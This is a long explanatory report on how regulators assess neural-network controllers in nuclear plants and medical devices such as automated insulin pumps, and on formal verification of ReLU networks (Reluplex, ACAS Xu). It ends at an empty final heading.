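Engineers reduce the shared portion through diversity, which means building channels that are less likely to fail for the same reason. When feedwater fails, the steam generator's level drops and the pressure in the reactor's own cooling water tends to rise, so a second channel could trip on high pressure, using hard-wired electronics instead of software. Using two networks provides less diversity than it appears to, because both are likely to have the same error if they learned from a simulator that models the swelling of the bubbles incorrectly. This is true even though retraining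 from a different random start changes all 4,481 numbers. Different data or a different simulator would help more, but nobody can say with confidence how much.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the failure probability p for a network. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper on principles by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. A cautious analyst would then have to assume that the network always fails. If the network is paired with a conventional channel that fails once in 1,000 demands, the claimed failure rate for the pair is still once in 1,000. The network may well improve safety in practice, but it gets no credit in the calculation, so a plant that needs 1 in 10,000 must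 achieve it with other equipment.

### Putting limits around a network

The three regulators, CNSC, ONR and NRC, accept this consequence and suggest that confidence may have to come from the architecture around the AI. They sort applications by how serious a failure would be and how much the AI does on its own. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system could do serious harm through a hidden error, but people have time to check its output. AI-optimised control and protection algorithms are in the hardest group, where a failure could do serious harm and nobody may be able to check the output in time. For these, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to contain its failures.

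Their main advice is to use the simplest technology that will do the job and to put conventional limits on the AI's inputs and outputs. If every output within the limits is safe, the plant depends on the limits, and errors by the network can do little harm. For the feedwater controller, a conventional program could cap how fast the valve moves. A fixed cap on the valve's position would be less useful, because a fully open valve is right only in some conditions.

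Limiting the output range does not work for a reactor trip, because the only outputs are "trip" and "don't trip", and both must be available even though the wrong one can be dangerous. A designer could let the network add trips but never block one initiated by a conventional channel. The network could then do little direct harm except by shutting the plant down unnecessarily, but the conventional channels would still have to provide all the protection claimed in the safety case. Trusted backups raise similar problems in other industries.

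The regulators doubt that testing alone can give any significant assurance, because most AI systems have too many internal states. They accept that better analysis might one day justify using AI where failure has serious consequences. They also give an example where the benefits already appear to outweigh the risks. A machine that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box might occasionally damage the box, but it would spare workers a radiation dose. The paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance, and each regulator can still reject a use that another has accepted.

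### Rules that assume a person

In June 2023 the NRC also began assessing its own regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe methods the agency accepts. It published the report in October 2024, according to the NRC. The Southwest Research Institute carried out the analysis. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it examined whether AI had a possible use within each guide's scope, whether the guide was flexible enough to allow that use, and whether it gave a reviewer enough help to evaluate it. The institute found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories.

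| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The guide assumes that a person performs a task that software could perform |
| Special computations | Too little guidance for judging a calculation made with AI |
| Preoperational and initial testing | AI may need tests that existing programmes do not include |
| Habitability under autonomous operation | Rules for breathable, low-radiation control rooms may need to focus on equipment if no people are there |
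| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | The guide assumes that people carry out routine checks |
| Software for safety-related applications | Existing guidance is adequate but may need a supplement |
| Radiation safety support | The guide reserves tasks for certified professionals that AI tools could take on |
| Training and human factors | Unclear what operators should learn, and whether they need a switch to take over |

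More guides fall under periodic testing than under any other category, but periodic testing is a special case of implied manual actions. The institute concluded that the main potential for conflict is where the rules assume a human actor. A guide might tell the operator to confirm that backup feedwater is flowing and to start a pump by hand if it isn't. Whether a learned controller could do this instead is often a question of wording, since most of the regulations require only that someone or something completes the action.

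An operator who reads a separate flow gauge is a diverse check on the automatic system, even if the guide was not written with that in mind. If the plant replaces the operator with a network that uses the automatic system's own sensors, it loses a layer of defence that may never have appeared in a failure calculation. Before changing "operator" to "operator or software" in the guide, anyone revising it would need to know what the operator was contributing.

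Operators can also fail as a safety layer. At Arkansas Nuclear One in 2010, operators did not properly complete a transfer of control-rod control from automatic to manual, and reactor power rose too high within about 40 seconds. Handover would matter more with a learned controller. CNSC, ONR and NRC observe that reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits of conventional equipment and readily notice when a circuit malfunctions. Operators cannot memorise a network in the same way, and they may second-guess its good actions or stop checking it. The NRC reviews control-room designs under separate guidance, NUREG-0711, which includes trials with operators.

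The assessment also found a few regulations that rule out a purely data-driven method. The NRC requires physics-based models with particular attributes for modelling the emergency core cooling system and the fracture toughness of metal. Other regulations generally do not prescribe a method of calculation.

### From gap analysis to guidance

The Southwest Research Institute advised the NRC to write new general guides on problems common to several subject areas, such as data quality, tests for rare events and fail-safe design. In February 2025 the agency was still considering whether to write one central guide on AI, according to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025). That September, a staff working group presented nine options in *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025). The group preferred forms of guidance that ranged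 from an internal desk guide to a universal regulatory guide on AI. It least favored new rulemaking, revising guides one by one, relying on professional societies' AI standards, and making no changes. It recommended that each subject area choose its own form of guidance, starting with the uses closest to deployment.

Learned control is not among those uses. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* shows that the agency has run a tabletop exercise with two national laboratories on machine learning for monitoring equipment condition, and that a draft report was on the agenda of its March 2026 symposium. No talk on that agenda has reactor control in its title. The goals of the agency's current AI strategy, set out in Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, concern the NRC's own staff and systems. After an executive order of 29 September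 2026, the agency began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its communications. The NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.

International work has had similar priorities. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs RegLab, a "sandbox" in which regulators, plant operators and technology companies work through a hypothetical application together without approving anything. Its first exercise, in 2025, was about AI for detecting anomalies in live plant data. Participants built a mock safety and security case for it, then examined the case in two workshops, as Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reported when the results came out in April.

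The participants concluded that explainability alone is not enough where a mistake could seriously affect safety. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* adds that they wanted AI systems to give quantified justifications that an auditor could check, and still regarded defence in depth, the use of several independent barriers, as fundamental. If a plant used AI to justify running closer to its operating limits, for example, they wanted diverse barriers, which could include a physics model or fixed rules to corroborate the AI's output. The reasoning is the same as in the two-channel calculation. An explanation may help a person catch an error, but it is hardly an independent check if it comes from the same network and data.

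The exercise did not test a real system, so it is better evidence of what regulators will ask for than of what AI can do. OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project* (2025) lists operational support, safety case preparation and cyber security as its topics for 2026 and 2027. Britain's nuclear regulator also ran a seven-month sandbox on computer vision and data classification, and reported on it in May 2026 (ONR, 2026).

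### What a reactor controller would have to learn

Microreactors, which typically produce a few megawatts, are an obvious candidate for learned control because their designers hope to run them with few people on site. In many designs, rotating drums around the core carry a neutron absorber on one side, and turning the absorber away from the core raises the power. Engineers would probably train a controller by reinforcement learning, which means that they first need a simulated reactor. The simplest useful one, the point kinetics model, treats the whole core as a single point:

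dn/dt = ((ρ − b)/Λ)·n + λC

dC/dt = (b/Λ)·n − λC

Here n is the power and ρ, the reactivity, is the imbalance between neutron production and loss, which the drums adjust. Λ is the average time between generations of neutrons. A small fraction b of the neutrons, about 0.65% in ordinary uranium fuel, appears late, when certain fission products (C) decay at a rate λ. These late neutrons make a reactor controllable. While ρ stays well below b, the power changes over seconds or minutes. If ρ exceeds b, the power can multiply in a fraction of a second, too quickly for a drum to turn back. A mechanical stop or a conventional limiter on the drums is therefore more valuable than a penalty in the training score.

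The network could take in the power, the demand and the core temperature, put out a drum speed, and receive a penalty whenever power and demand differ. What it learns depends on the reactor model used in training. A model that treats the core as a single point can't show one side running hotter than the other when the drums turn unevenly. After a cut in power, xenon-135, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up for hours, so a network trained only on five-minute runs gets almost no experience of it.

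Performance figures also need a fair baseline, usually a PID controller. Like the altitude law, a PID controller uses the error and its rate of change, but it adds a third term for accumulated past error. The comparison is fair only if the PID controller is well tuned, because beating a badly tuned one shows very little about how well a network performs.

An average error can also hide brief, large errors. Suppose the demand stays at 100% for 300 minutes. The network is off by 0.05 percentage points for 295 minutes and runs 15 points too high for the other five, while a PID controller is always off by 0.3 points. Both have an average error of about 0.3 points, but if the protection system trips the reactor at 110%, only the network would cause a trip. A useful study would therefore report the largest error and the number of trips. It would also include runs on a more detailed simulator than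 the one used for training.

### Where learned control could enter first

Non-safety control is the most likely place to start. The protection system does not depend on the feedwater controller, and engineers can put conventional limits on the valve. They can also run a network alongside the existing controller for months without connecting it to the valve, and compare the two.

Non-safety control systems affect safety because they affect how often the plant needs protection. CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of an AI system that recommends less turbine maintenance. The turbine then trips more often, which trips the reactor more often and places more demands on the safety systems. Suppose a protection system fails once in 10,000 demands. With one demand a year, the plant can expect an unprotected event about once in 10,000 years. If a poor feedwater controller raises that to five demands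 a year, the plant can expect one about every 2,000 years, even though the protection system is unchanged. An applicant would need to show that the learned controller does not cause more trips than the one it replaces.

A network is much less promising for protection functions. The conventional logic is short, its failure rates are better understood, and shutting down is usually the safe response. A network might detect some accidents earlier, but that ability is probably best used to advise the operators or add trips, with the conventional channels left intact.

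### Are the existing rules flexible enough?

The NRC describes its framework as "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI, with some areas that need clarification. A good argument for this view is that rules such as the single-failure criterion state what a system must achieve, so an applicant can try to meet them with a learned controller. Detailed AI rules written now could also lock in methods that soon become outdated. At an NRC workshop in September 2024, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's American trade association, called for a flexible framework, and companies asked the agency to consider sandboxes for safety-related uses (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence*).

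Much of the best criticism comes from the NRC's own staff and contractor. The Southwest Research Institute asked separately whether a guide allows AI and whether it helps anyone evaluate it. A guide can do the first without the second, and the institute judged the guidance on AI computations generally insufficient for evaluation. Dennis points out that without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an application is complete. He recommends early meetings and shared drafts, which should help the first applicants but would leave the standard of evidence to be worked out case by case.

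The critics have the better argument about non-safety control. A company could propose a learned feedwater controller today, but it would have to guess how much data and how many simulated rare events would satisfy a reviewer. Guidance could settle much of that without new rules. It would change less for protection systems, because analysts would still have no failure probability for a network to put into the calculation.

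## Medical devices: clinical trials, simulators and planned updates

Medical regulators can assess a neural network without knowing its failure probability because they weigh a device's benefits against its risks, and a manufacturer can measure much of both by testing the device on patients. People with type 1 diabetes, for example, already give themselves dangerous overdoses of insulin by mistake, so a controller that sometimes gets the dose wrong may still be safer than the treatment it replaces. Aviation's limits on failure rates don't take into account whether a new system is safer than the one it replaces.

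### Routes to market and the standards behind them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device itself is safe and effective. Most class II devices need only a "510(k)" clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. A new type of device with no predicate starts in class III whatever its risk, but the FDA can move it to a lower class through a process called De Novo. The legal standard is "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness, with no numerical threshold.

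Manufacturers also follow process standards such as ISO 14971, which covers risk management. Under this standard, they list the hazards, estimate how severe and how likely each harm is, and reduce the risks. They then judge whether the benefits outweigh the remaining risks, and revise the estimates as reports come in from users.

IEC 62304, the software standard, assigns class C to software that could contribute to death or serious injury, so its letters run in the opposite order from aviation's levels. To choose the class, the manufacturer assumes that the software will fail and considers what harm could follow after protections outside the software have acted. A cautious nuclear analyst makes the same assumption about a network, but here it only determines how much development work the manufacturer must do. Class C requires a detailed design for each software unit. As in avionics, developers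 can write such a design for the code that does the arithmetic but not for the network's weights.

A third standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers physiologic closed-loop controllers, which measure something in a patient's body and adjust a treatment in response. The patient is part of the loop, so the manufacturer has to establish how patients respond and how much they vary. The device also needs a fallback mode for when it can no longer control the treatment safely. The FDA gave similar advice in its 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices.

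### Why insulin is hard to control

Automated insulin delivery is the most developed example. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). High glucose damages organs over years, while very low glucose can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death within hours.

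An autopilot that raises the nose too far can lower it again. An insulin pump cannot take insulin back, and each dose keeps working for several hours. A simple dosing law therefore subtracts the insulin that is still active:

dose (units) = (glucose − target) / sensitivity − active insulin

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 45 mg/dL. At 200 mg/dL, with a target of 110 and no active insulin, the control law gives 2 units. An algorithm that didn't subtract active insulin might give 2 units at every five-minute reading, or 24 units in the first hour.

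A correct control law can still overdose someone if the sensor is wrong. If it reads 200 when the true value is 110, the same 2 units would push glucose towards 20. Designers guard against this with dose limits. A limit of 1 extra unit in two hours would stop the fall at about 65, which the person can treat with sugar. But it would also slow treatment for someone who really is at 300 and needs more than 4 units. In a trial of a dose calculator called PEPPER, safety limits constrained a median of 5% of the recommended doses. This figure comes from *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of seven randomised trials by Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026).

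The safe fallback is also less obvious than in a reactor, where shutting down is usually safe. Stopping insulin is safe for a short time, but after several hours it can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. According to the clearance record reproduced by the consulting firm Innolitics, the Omnipod 5 system limits insulin rather than stopping it, giving no more than the preprogrammed background dose after 20 minutes without sensor data.

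### What the FDA requires of a glucose controller

In 2019 Tandem Diabetes Care asked the FDA to classify Control-IQ, a dosing algorithm that works with separately cleared sensors and pumps. The agency created a new class II device type, the interoperable automated glycemic controller, with "special controls" that every later product of the type must meet. *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (FDA, 2022) lists these controls and matches each hazard with the evidence used to address it.

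| Hazard | Main evidence or safeguard |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate dose | Clinical data, software validation, user training |
| Hidden software flaws | Software validation, tests of the risk controls |
| Poorer performance in children | Clinical data from children, otherwise a warning against use |
| Lost connection to sensor or pump | Tests that treatment stays safe during and after the interruption |
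| Incorrect use | A study with intended users, training, labelling |

The rule requires developers to trace each hazard to a control, and each control to a test in the finished device. They can do this for a neural network without having to trace requirements to individual weights. For example, the hazard might be an overdose caused by a false sensor reading and the control a dose limit, which engineers can test by feeding in false readings. The rule doesn't mention neural networks, and the type of algorithm doesn't affect whether a product fits the definition.

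It also sets few numerical thresholds. The clinical data, for instance, must be "appropriate, as determined by FDA", so a manufacturer learns the required standard mainly from earlier clearances and meetings with reviewers. In the 510(k) route, a device is judged largely by comparison with its predicate. A network may use different technology from its predicate, but it must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer could argue that a network with the same sensor, pump and dose limits as its predicate meets this test, but a reviewer could answer that the network's response to unusual inputs raises a new question.

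When the FDA authorised the first such controller, it acknowledged that wrong dose calculations and delayed delivery could still occur, MobiHealthNews reported.

### What clinical trials can and cannot detect

A clinical trial tests a device together with the person using it, so it can reveal problems that no test of the software alone would find. Rodrigues and colleagues describe a trial of ABC4D, a calculator that adapts its advice to each user. Participants accepted 78.7% of its meal doses, compared with 93.5% of those from an ordinary calculator, and their glucose control was no better.

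Trials are much less able to detect rare events. Researchers at three US diabetes centres enrolled 102 young children in a 13-week trial of Control-IQ (Healthcare Purchasing News). That is only about 25 patient-years, including the comparison group. If a controller caused one fatal overdose per 1,000 patient-years, a trial of this size would have a 97% chance of recording none, but 100,000 users would suffer about 100 deaths a year. That rate is about one death per 9 million hours, more than a hundred times aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure.

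The FDA can require manufacturers to keep collecting data after launch to look for rare harms. Every controller of this type must also log its commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections. This approach detects some problems only after patients have experienced them, which is easier to defend when the older treatment also causes frequent harm.

### Virtual patients

Developers usually test a new algorithm on simulated patients before it reaches real ones. The best-known simulator comes from the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova. In 2008 the FDA accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop insulin algorithms. The simulator did not replace human trials, but it let researchers start them much sooner.

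The simulator represents digestion, insulin absorption and glucose use with about a dozen linked equations. A much older and simpler model shows the idea:

dG/dt = −(p₁ + X)·G + p₁·G₀ + M

dX/dt = −p₂·X + p₃·(I − I₀)

G is glucose and M is the glucose arriving from a meal. I is the insulin in the blood, and G₀ and I₀ are the resting levels of glucose and insulin. Insulin acts through X, which rises and falls more slowly than I, so a dose keeps lowering glucose after the controller stops delivering it. The constants differ between virtual patients. The simulator has 300 standard virtual patients, with 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children.

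Developers can run tests on simulated patients that no ethics committee would allow on people, such as a tenfold dosing error during sleep. But a hundred simulated adults will not cover every kind of body. If one adult in 200 responds unusually to insulin, a random group of 100 has about a 61% chance of including no such person.

Results also depend on how much the virtual patients vary from day to day. *Glucose Prediction under Variable-Length Time-Stamped Daily Events* reported a typical error of 11.3 mg/dL when predicting glucose 30 minutes ahead. An earlier model had achieved 8.6 mg/dL, but with virtual patients who varied far less. If developers train and test a learned controller in the same simulator, an error in the simulator's physiology affects both training and testing, so the test will not reveal it.

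### A network that copies a controller

The university's Center for Diabetes Technology had developed a controller that uses model predictive control. At each reading, it predicts the effects of possible future doses, searches for the best sequence and gives the first dose in that sequence. The search takes computing power, which is scarce in a small pump. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to produce the same doses without the search. They generated the training data by running the original controller for about 4.5 million simulated days.

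Fifteen adults with type 1 diabetes then used each version for 20 hours in a hotel, in random order, according to the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024). Rodrigues and colleagues give the detailed results.

| Measure | Original controller | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 87.25% | 86.08% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.79% | 1.88% |
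| Mean glucose | 132.3 mg/dL | 130.0 mg/dL |
| Computing time per dose | 8.3 ms | 1.4 ms |

After statistical adjustment, time in range differed by 0.63 percentage points, or about 8 minutes in a 20-hour session. The network met the researchers' preset criteria, and nobody had an adverse event. The sixfold reduction in computation matters mainly because it helps the controller fit into a cheap, low-power pump. Speed matters less, since such systems typically dose every five minutes. The network's running time is also easier to predict because it needs no iterative search.

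The trial shows that the network worked with real sensors, pumps and people and had no gross fault, but it shows little else about safety. Each controller ran for 300 hours in total, on people who already used automated delivery, and the trial was too small to establish formally that the network was no worse than the other controller. The team that developed both controllers also ran the trial, with public funding and equipment from Tandem and the sensor maker Dexcom.

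The researchers also ran a more informative comparison in the background, feeding both algorithms the same inputs. The recommended doses differed by 0.031 units per hour on average, which is about 3% for someone whose background dose is 1 unit per hour. As with Collins Aerospace's network for suggesting cruise altitudes, engineers have a reference they can run on any input, so they can make millions of such comparisons without a patient.

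The same university later built a much smaller network for a system called AIDANET. Rodrigues and colleagues report that 99% of the network's small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the reference algorithm's, and that the two never differed when glucose was below 70. At one decision every five minutes, the remaining 1% would be about three doses a day, and the 99% figure does not show how large the errors in those doses could be.

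Copying also limits how well the network can perform, because the network inherits the original's mistakes. The university hopes that networks will eventually learn from the person wearing the pump. Such a network might control glucose better, but the more it differs from the original, the less comparing the two can show about its safety.

### Trials and clearances in 2025 and 2026

Commercial automated insulin systems usually use model predictive control, PID control or fuzzy logic, which applies graded if-then rules. According to the review *Closed-loop therapy*, all approved systems still need the user to announce meals. Injected insulin acts more slowly than food raises glucose, so a controller that waits for glucose to rise responds too late. But *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* points out that people often misjudge their carbohydrates or forget to enter them.

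AIDANET can work without announcements. Forlenza, Moscoso-Vasquez and colleagues tested it on 34 adolescents and adults for five days in a hotel and seven at home (*AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*). Mean glucose was 163.8 mg/dL, compared with 177.9 on their usual systems, and participants spent no more time with low glucose. They went from four meal doses a day to none. This is better evidence of benefit than the 15-person trial, although 12 days is short and the supervised hotel stay may have improved the results. Registry entries on TrialX describe a further trial with four-week phases.

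The FDA continued to clear other kinds of dosing algorithms. The DreaMed Diabetes app MODI recommends doses directly to adults with type 2 diabetes who inject insulin, without requiring a clinician to review each change, according to the company's announcement, *DreaMed Receives FDA Clearance for MODI, Bringing Automated Insulin Dose Recommendations* (2026). The FDA then cleared Beta Bionics' new pump algorithm, according to RTTNews' *Beta Bionics' 3D Intelligence Algorithm Wins FDA Clearance* (2026). Neither company said in its announcement whether its algorithm was a trained model. MiniMed (2026) described its fully closed-loop technology as still investigational.

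### Authorising changes in advance

Developers can retrain a network whenever they have new data, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA submission. In December 2022 Congress created an exception in section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer can make such a change without a new submission if the change follows a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised.

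The current advice is in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August for devices that use AI. It replaced the FDA's December 2024 version and keeps the same three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand.
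- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The 2024 version covered both changes that engineers make by hand and "continuous learning", in which software updates the model automatically. Aviation has nothing comparable, because the FAA expects every retrained network to go through safety assurance again.

A plan covers only a limited set of changes. If a change is not in the plan, or the manufacturer can't follow the protocol, the change presumably needs a new submission, as the design firm StarFish Medical explains. In a parallel draft for all kinds of devices, quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, the FDA recommends only "a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". The consultancy The FDA Group lists changes that the draft treats as unsuitable, including fixes for safety problems,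 new patient populations and most changes that may need new clinical data.

The FDA also has broader draft guidance on developing and maintaining AI-enabled devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025).

### Retraining a dosing network

Suppose the FDA has cleared a dosing network for adults with type 1 diabetes, along with a plan that lets the manufacturer retrain the weights on data from adult users. The inputs, sensor, insulin and dose limits must stay the same. Engineers first test each retrained version on recorded readings kept out of training, and reject any that gives extra insulin when glucose is below 70 mg/dL. They then run the new version on virtual patients. Time below 70 may be at most 0.5 percentage points above the cleared version's 1.8%, and time in range may not fall. A version that passes goes to a small group of users first, with a way to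 restore the old weights.

| Retrained version | Time below 70 mg/dL | Intended users | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.9% | Adults with type 1 diabetes | Release under the plan, if it passes the other tests |
| Second | 2.5% | Adults with type 1 diabetes | Fails the protocol |
| Third | 1.7% | Children as well | Outside the plan |

The manufacturer can't widen the margin after seeing the result to make the second version pass. The third version has the best score, but the plan doesn't cover children. Real products have also gone through separate clearance for new uses. Tandem obtained clearance for Control-IQ+ in pregnancy based on a randomised trial (Tandem Diabetes Care), and Medtronic obtained one for faster-acting insulins (Medtronic, 2026).

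Comparing every version with the one the FDA cleared prevents small increases in time below 70 mg/dL from adding up across updates. If the protocol instead compared each version with the one before, four updates could each add 0.5 points and raise that time from 1.8% to 3.8%, or from 26 minutes a day to 55. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, a manufacturer must likewise compare a follow-on product with the predicate as it was before any planned changes.

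Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass by luck. If each has a 5% chance of passing, a manufacturer that tries 20 such versions, with independent results, has a 64% chance of passing at least one. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

It is uncertain whether the FDA would authorise such a plan for a network that doses insulin. Recorded data show only how patients responded to the old network's doses, so the simulator has to estimate how the same patients would have responded to the new network's doses. Relying on the simulator seems reasonable when retraining only brings the network closer to a trusted controller. It is harder to justify when the aim is to dose differently, because the manufacturer may then need new clinical data, and changes that need such data usually fall outside a plan. The FDA's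 2024 version encourages manufacturers of high-risk devices to discuss their plans with the agency early.

### The position in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 generally puts closed-loop treatment systems in class III, its highest risk class. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, reviews the technical and clinical evidence before the manufacturer can sell the device. The notified body must also approve later changes that could affect safety or performance. As adopted in 2017, the Regulation has no equivalent of section 515C.

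The EU's AI Act is closer to the American approach, because changes that the provider determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification" requiring a new assessment under that Act. But the notified body still has a role under device law. A manufacturer with an authorised American plan could release the first retrained version in the United States as soon as it passed the protocol, but might still have to wait for approval in Europe.

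## Proving properties of a neural network controller

Clinical trials and simulator runs show how a controller behaves only on the inputs that come up. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, which can cover every input in a stated range and is the kind of evidence a case for level A in aviation would need. For a network N, engineers choose a set X of inputs and a set Y of safe outputs, then try to prove that N(x) is in Y for every x in X. For the altitude controller, X might be every reading in which the aircraft is 500 to 1,000 feet low, is not climbing and is flying at 220 to 320 knots, and Y could be every command that raises the nose.

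### A proof by hand

Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5)

The input x lies between 0 and 1, and the claim is that y never exceeds 0.6.

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which works out the range of each unit separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Their difference, y, therefore lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 1 − 0 = 1. Since 1 is more than 0.6, this range doesn't prove the claim. It doesn't disprove it either, because y could reach 1 only if x were 1 in the first unit and 0.5 or less in the second. That is impossible because both units receive the same x, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for this.

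A better proof splits the range at x = 0.5, where the second unit switches on. Below that point the unit outputs zero, so y = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. Above it, y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. The output is therefore always between 0 and 0.5, and the claim is true. The x terms cancel in the upper half because every unit is fixed as on or off. Without that cancellation, interval arithmetic would still give a range of 0 to 1 there, even after the split.

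If the claim had been that y never exceeds 0.4, the same reasoning would have produced a counterexample, such as x = 0.45. A counterexample is also useful, because engineers can run it on the real network and see the fault.

### Reluplex and the tools that followed

At Stanford, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) automated this reasoning for networks with hundreds of ReLUs. Their algorithm, Reluplex, searches for a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex cannot handle a ReLU directly, so Reluplex treats the unit's total and its output as separate variables and allows their values to temporarily violate the ReLU relationship.

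In the small example, Reluplex would search for an x that makes y greater than 0.6. It might start with x = 0.7 and the second unit's output at 0, which gives y = 0.7. But that unit's total is 0.2, so its output should also be 0.2. Correcting this lowers y to 0.5, which is too small, and raising x to compensate makes the unit's output wrong again. After five such repairs to the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. Since y is at most 0.5 with the unit off and exactly 0.5 with it on, there is no counterexample and the claim is proved.

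Waiting before splitting is meant to avoid most of the splits. A network with 300 ReLUs has about 2 × 10^90 possible on-off patterns. Katz and colleagues found that after they had split on about a tenth of the units, the resulting bounds often fixed all the others.

No one can guarantee such luck for every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, by showing that a ReLU network can encode any puzzle of a famously hard type. Each clue in the puzzle requires at least one of three yes-or-no statements to be true. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check a clue:

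1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

The result for each clue equals 1 if any of its statements is true and 0 if none is. A network that adds up these results can reach the full total only if the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can do that.

Later tools mostly use branch-and-bound. They calculate a quick bound on the output, and if the bound is too loose, they split on a unit or on the input range and try again on each branch. They also use better bounds than intervals. In the example, the second unit's output is never below α(x − 0.5), for any α between 0 and 1, so:

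y ≤ x − α(x − 0.5)

With α = 0, the bound is as poor as the interval result. With α = 1, the x terms cancel and y is at most 0.5, which proves the claim without splitting. α,β-CROWN, a tool developed mainly at American universities, adjusts thousands of such slopes automatically on a graphics processor. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case, but good bounds let it discard most branches early.

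### Forty-five networks for avoiding collisions

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers described encounters with a probability model, computed the best advice for each situation in advance, and stored the results in a lookup table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the raw output takes hundreds of gigabytes. Even after the designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a recent flight management computer has about half a gigabyte of memory.

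Researchers therefore trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes in five quantities: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The advice with the lowest score is chosen. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

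Engineers had tested the earlier collision-avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that this could not rule out a wrong answer between the tested points, and used Reluplex to check ten properties instead.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
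| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in a particular region, such as "strong right" for a near intruder approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 for each | All proved | 89 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | |
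| Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

The runs that finished took about ten days of computing in all. That was slow, but earlier specialised tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden units. On eight simpler problems involving these networks, with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

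The counterexample in the last row identified a real fault, where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

Katz and colleagues also checked how sensitive one network was to small input changes. Around one test point, they proved that no change of up to 0.025 (in the network's scaled units) could alter the advice, and found that a change of 0.05 could. The FAA would want such evidence for the whole operational design domain, not just one point. To prove, for example, that a 10-foot altimeter error never changes the altitude controller's command by more than half a degree, a tool has to analyse two copies of the network together, which doubles the number of ReLUs. In 2017 Reluplex could do this only for small networks.

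### What current tools can do

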